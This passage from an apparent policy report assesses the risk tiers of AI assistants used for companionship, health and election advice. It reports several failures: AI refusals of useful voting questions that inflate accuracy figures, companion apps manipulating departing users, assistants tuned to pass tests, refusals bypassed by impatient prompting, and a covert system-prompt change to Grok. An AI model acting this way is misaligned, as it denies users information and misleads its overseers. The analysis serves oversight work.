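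Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) called the bill vague and asked for objective requirements that companies could test. That is a fair demand, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) shows one way to meet it. The researchers had a GPT model chat with companion apps, sent a goodbye message and checked the replies for six kinds of emotional manipulation, such as implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot. Companies could run a similar test for isolation by telling the app that a friend has invited the user to dinner.

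The app could continue if its maker removed these replies. It would still be high risk if its maker openly trained it to increase users' attachment.

**The health agency's bot** tells users that the agency runs it and that it aims to correct false claims about vaccines. The agency chose the direction, so the use starts as declared, and the serious stakes raise it to high risk. It then moves back down because the agency is open about its aim, doesn't gain from making people sicker, and has tests showing that people end up better informed. The campaign chatbot can't move down this way, because a campaign gains a vote whether or not the voter benefits.

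If the agency hid its role and the bot posed as a neutral adviser, the use would be high risk even if every answer stayed the same. It wouldn't be prohibited, because the agency still wouldn't gain from users' losses. If disclosure halved the bot's effect, as it did for the political chatbot, the public would keep some false beliefs that a secret bot could have corrected, but the secret bot would still be high risk.

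An agency also shouldn't be the only judge of what is true, particularly when the bot defends the agency's record. Someone independent should write the test questions. If the agency would benefit from people believing a false account of its mistakes, the answer to the third question changes and the bot stays in the high-risk tier.

### Which cut-offs rest on evidence

There is good evidence for not accepting an AI label as disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, at least for one persuasive chatbot and UK adults. There is also good reason not to sort uses by the size of the shift in belief alone, since correcting conspiracy beliefs can move people more than covert political persuasion does. The DeepMind experiments support testing each serious subject and country separately, because results in one often didn't carry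 over to another.

The evidence is less helpful for setting exact numbers. The 5-point cut-off for shifts away from the truth is based partly on how large an experiment is practical. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 2,450 in each group for a 2-point difference. A regulator could reasonably require the larger experiment for an assistant with a hundred million users, but it would be a heavy burden for a small company.

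The requirement that half of users understand a disclosure is a judgement about how many people it is acceptable to leave uninformed. The cut-off for wide reach is also a judgement. If it were 5 million people instead of 100,000, the shop assistant with 3 million customers would drop from high risk to declared. Researchers can estimate how much money those customers lose, but whether the loss justifies an independent review is a value judgement.

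Prohibiting the companion app's behaviour for adults also rests on a value judgement. Someone who gives more weight to adults' freedom might prefer to warn them clearly and let them choose. The argument against this is that the app weakens the outside relationships that could help users notice a problem and leave.

The procedure's most important value judgement is that secrecy counts against a use even when it does no measurable harm. Someone who cares only about outcomes could remove the questions about disclosure and who gains. The secret health bot would then be no worse than the open one, and could be better if it corrected more people. But the general assistant that secretly favoured "yes" with true facts would drop from prohibited to high risk, the same tier as an honest campaign chatbot.

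## Checking the tiers after release

The procedure in the previous section assigns a use to a tier based on seven answers, and an operator has to give most of them before anyone has used the product. Some of the answers will be wrong, and others will go out of date. The operator can find these by sampling conversations, repeating a fixed set of test questions and keeping a record of what has changed. Regulators can demand those records and test the assistant from an ordinary account without the company's help.

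### Signs of harm in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper calls this harm "disempowerment", meaning that people end up with inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

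A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest at one of four levels, from "none" to "severe". Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the ratings mostly describe the potential for harm. The researchers separately counted conversations where harm visibly happened, such as when the user acted on a false belief or expressed regret.

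| What could be distorted | Moderate | Severe | Share rated severe | Share with visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI validates a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Values | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user hands over moral judgement systematically | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

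These shares are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. These differences support giving one assistant different tiers for different uses, and they suggest which uses to test first. The most common distortion of beliefs was agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Fabrication was rare, so fact-checking would miss much of the problem.

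An operator also can't rely on users' ratings to reveal that users are being misled. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average where there were signs of distorted values or actions, probably because the sign was often regret. These results come only from people who chose to rate a conversation, and they aren't typical users.

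Sharma and colleagues think their counts of visible harm are probably too low, because a user who later regrets following advice may never return to tell Claude. Classifier errors, however, could inflate the figures. The 95% interval for visibly distorted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error. When the researchers checked the larger model against human raters, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's, but that standard counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a match. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.076%.

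The study also has no comparison group. A friend who heard only one side of a quarrel might have agreed just as readily that the partner was a narcissist, in which case Claude's excess shift would be zero. An operator can use transcripts to decide where to run an experiment, but not as a substitute for one.

### Why a good detector is mostly wrong

Suppose 100 in a million chats are harmful, a tenth of the share in the first section's example. As in that example, the detector catches 90% of harmful chats (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of harmless ones (its specificity).

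- Harmful chats flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Harmless chats flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of flags that are right: 90/(90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Catching every harmful chat would add only ten correct flags. Specificity matters more, and it would have to reach about 99.99% before even half the flags were right. Running a second, equally accurate detector on the flagged chats would leave 81 harmful chats and about 100 harmless ones, but only if the two detectors made unrelated mistakes. Both might well wrongly flag a novelist's dialogue for a manipulative character.

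Real rates can be even lower. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests breaking its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, or 20 in a million. The same detector would catch 18 of those 20 and raise roughly 10,000 false alarms.

Having a person read the flagged chats would intrude considerably on users' privacy. At two minutes each, checking all 10,089 would take about 336 hours, nearly all of it spent reading the conversations of people who had neither done wrong nor been harmed. Many of those conversations would be about illness or a failing marriage. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by having software group the conversations and write summaries without identifying details, which is enough to learn how often something happens in a particular use.

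Even the estimated overall rate of harmful chats can be far off if the operator is slightly wrong about the detector's specificity. If the operator assumes 99% but the true figure is 98.9%, the detector will wrongly flag about 11,000 chats per million, and the operator will estimate some 1,220 harmful chats per million when there are 100. Comparisons over time are safer because a constant error largely cancels out. If flags double in the week after a change to the assistant's instructions, while the users and topics stay the same, the operator has a good reason to investigate.

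Automatic penalties make little sense given these numbers. Suspending every flagged account would punish 111 innocent users for each correct suspension, and a fine per flag would mainly penalise companies for having many users. It is better to treat a flag as a reason to test the assistant. Penalties can depend on facts that can be established without a classifier, such as an undisclosed sponsor or a missing record of the assistant's instructions.

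### Tests of political balance

Testers can check an assistant by asking it their own questions, without reading anyone's conversations. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair asks for the same kind of response from opposing sides, such as a case for the Democrats' healthcare policy and a case for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

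In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 showed less political bias in its own testing than any of its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Both results can be true because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its predecessors, while Anthropic compared it with competitors.

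Both companies designed the tests on which they did well, and they had a political reason to want good scores. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic did release its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. It also tried GPT-5 as the grader, which agreed with Claude on 92% of individual judgements about even-handedness. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The high agreement between the two models suggests that the grading is consistent, but both could miss the same kinds of bias.

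The scores are a weaker basis for comparing companies than they appear. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It found that system prompts can noticeably change the result. A score therefore applies to a model with particular instructions, not to a product that another business builds on the same model.

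In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for its newer Claude models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run site, criticizes the pages it checked for omitting the number of prompt pairs, the grader and a margin of error. The site ran its own test, in which a grader from outside Anthropic judged two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 mirror-prompt pairs. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, because a model with a true rate of about 90% could also score 36 out of 36.

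A high average can also hide a strong slant on a single topic. With 1,350 pairs spread evenly over 150 topics, each topic has nine. A model that slanted all nine pairs about one ballot measure and no others would score 99.3%. Regulators should ask for the worst topic's score as well as the average. They should also check accuracy separately, since a model that argued equally well for a true claim and a false one would pass.

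Testing from a blank account may not be enough. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes MIT research on how chatbots' election answers differ between people. The researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

### Wrong answers about voting

A balanced assistant can still give every voter the wrong date. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test of seven AI services before the November midterms, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate on these questions was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

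McQue (2026) covered the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the testers did some of the testing through its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test replied that it had compared Claude's answers on that interface with its answers on the web and found them similar.

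This harm can happen without anyone intending it. Someone who misses the registration deadline because Claude gave a later date loses their vote, as does someone whom a campaign talks out of voting. Under the procedure, answering questions about how to vote is high risk if it leaves people at least 5 points further from the truth than the alternative would. Otherwise, it is an ordinary use.

Suppose everyone believes what they read and an official website would mislead 2% of voters, a figure invented for this example. An assistant that misleads 5.9% leaves people 3.9 points further from the truth on average than the website does, so it stays in the ordinary tier. If Claude's errors were as likely to mislead as the average chatbot's, it would mislead about 14%, which is 12 points worse than the website and enough to make this use high risk. But the testers examined answers rather than beliefs,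 and a regulator would need a measured figure for the website.

Error rates also depend heavily on who does the testing. In Forum AI's study of four chatbots, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Across all the questions in Gardner's sample, only 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. The questions and chatbots differed, so neither figure is a general error rate for AI.

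Some of the errors come from the web. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist. Wrong answers often came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written. Earlier that year, Anthropic used more than 600 prompts to check whether election questions made its models search the web. That check is useful, but searching doesn't help if the model then relies on an inaccurate page.

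Outsiders can exploit this. In October, a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that the firm had already appeared in AI services' answers about 15 races. The AI companies hadn't chosen to promote those numbers, and an operator who reviewed only its own instructions would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, it would have had to trace the claims to their source.

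### Changes that should reopen the question

Yearly reviews are too infrequent for a product that can change overnight. Each change below could make one of the original answers wrong, so it should trigger a new classification.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new sponsor or advertising | Nobody gains from steering users | Whether answers about the sponsor's products and its rivals' have changed |
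| Memory of past conversations | Users don't depend on the assistant | Whether a new account and one with months of history get different advice |
| A new user group, such as teenagers | Users are mostly not vulnerable | Results of the same tests with people from that group, in their language |
| A changed system prompt | The evidence sets the direction | Answers to a fixed list of questions, including unrelated ones |
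| A feature that suggests topics | Few users encounter the subject | How many users do now |

The last row comes from the field experiment on covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues estimate that without the economic news and suggested topics they added, reaching as many users would have taken 11 more weeks. These features didn't mention persuasion, so a company that reviewed only changes to its instructions would have overlooked them.

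Users can also change how they use an assistant. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share of US conversations with Claude about elections or voting rose from about 0.5% in late September to more than 5% on Election Day. People were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and ballot measures than in other contests, presumably because they knew less about them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Claude advising a vote for Karen Bass, the incumbent, in an open primary. An operator that sampled conversations only in a quiet month would badly underestimate this use, so an approaching election should also trigger a review.

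Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how quickly a use can stop fitting its risk tier. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

The declared purpose and the users were the same as the day before, but somebody had now chosen a direction for the assistant's influence without telling users, and the assistant reached many people. Under the procedure, those two conditions together are enough to make a use high risk. A test with questions about South Africa might have found the problem, but so would a test with questions about baseball that checked whether the answers stayed on baseball. Running a few hundred such questions after every change to the instructions would take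 little effort, and requiring a second person to approve each change would take even less.

People noticed Grok's behaviour because it was clumsy. If the new instruction had only affected answers to questions about South Africa, and had told Grok to use selected true facts, users would have had little reason to complain. To detect that kind of change, outsiders need a dated record of the instructions and the right to compare old answers with new ones.

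### Gaming and misfires

Companies will try to stay in the lower tiers, and the easiest way is to relabel the purpose of their service. A campaign could call its chatbot a "voter education" service, for example. But a chatbot that reaches the same conclusion whatever the facts isn't there to educate. A tester can check for this by swapping the two candidates' records and seeing whether the chatbot still recommends the same person. Internal targets are also evidence of a service's purpose. A company that pays its staff according to how many voters change their minds is running a persuasion service.

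A company could also **split one use into several**. The retailer with 3 million customers could run its assistant under 40 shop names, each with 75,000 customers and therefore below the cut-off for wide reach. Nearly identical instructions and a common owner would reveal the split. Regulators should add up everyone affected by the same aim, however many brands the company uses.

**Behaving well only during tests** is harder to spot. The dispute over Claude's voting answers shows that testers may reach a different version from the one the public uses, even when nobody is cheating. If an assistant does much better on a published test than on new questions of the same kind, its developer may have trained it for the test. Regulators should keep some questions secret and ask them from ordinary accounts.

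Some refusals last for only one message. In an NPR test, five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates in New York races. Bot Mutiny reports that after two or three prompts, which often just added that the voter was "in a hurry", four of them produced lists for a liberal and a conservative voter. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to draw out such answers and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Still, a company shouldn't get credit for a safeguard that fails when a user is impatient, and testers can check for this failure by sending a second and third message.

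It is less clear that the lists were harmful. The voters had said what they cared about, and matching candidates to those priorities let them choose the direction of any influence. If the lists described the candidates' positions accurately, refusing to provide them may have been worse.

**Refusing useful questions** is the main way a tier can go wrong, and it can make a company's accuracy figures look better. Suppose an assistant answers 100 voting questions and gets 14 wrong. Its maker then has it refuse the 40 hardest, and it gets 5 of the remaining 60 wrong. The error rate falls from 14% to about 8%, but users now get 55 correct answers instead of 86. Reports on accuracy should therefore include the number of refusals.

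They should also break refusals down by group. When Gardner's team asked the same voting questions in English and Spanish, 32% of the Spanish questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones. The cause may be a technical problem rather than excessive caution, but Spanish speakers lose the information either way.

A use placed in too high a tier is harder to notice than one placed too low, because people seldom complain about an answer they didn't know they could have had. One sign that a tier is too high is a run of independent reviews that find nothing wrong. Another is that smaller companies withdraw a feature while larger ones, which can afford the reviews, keep it. Regulators should look for both signs and move the use to a lower tier when tests support it. Otherwise every correction will move uses up, and after a few years the high-risk tier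 will include much of the ordinary advice it was meant to exclude.
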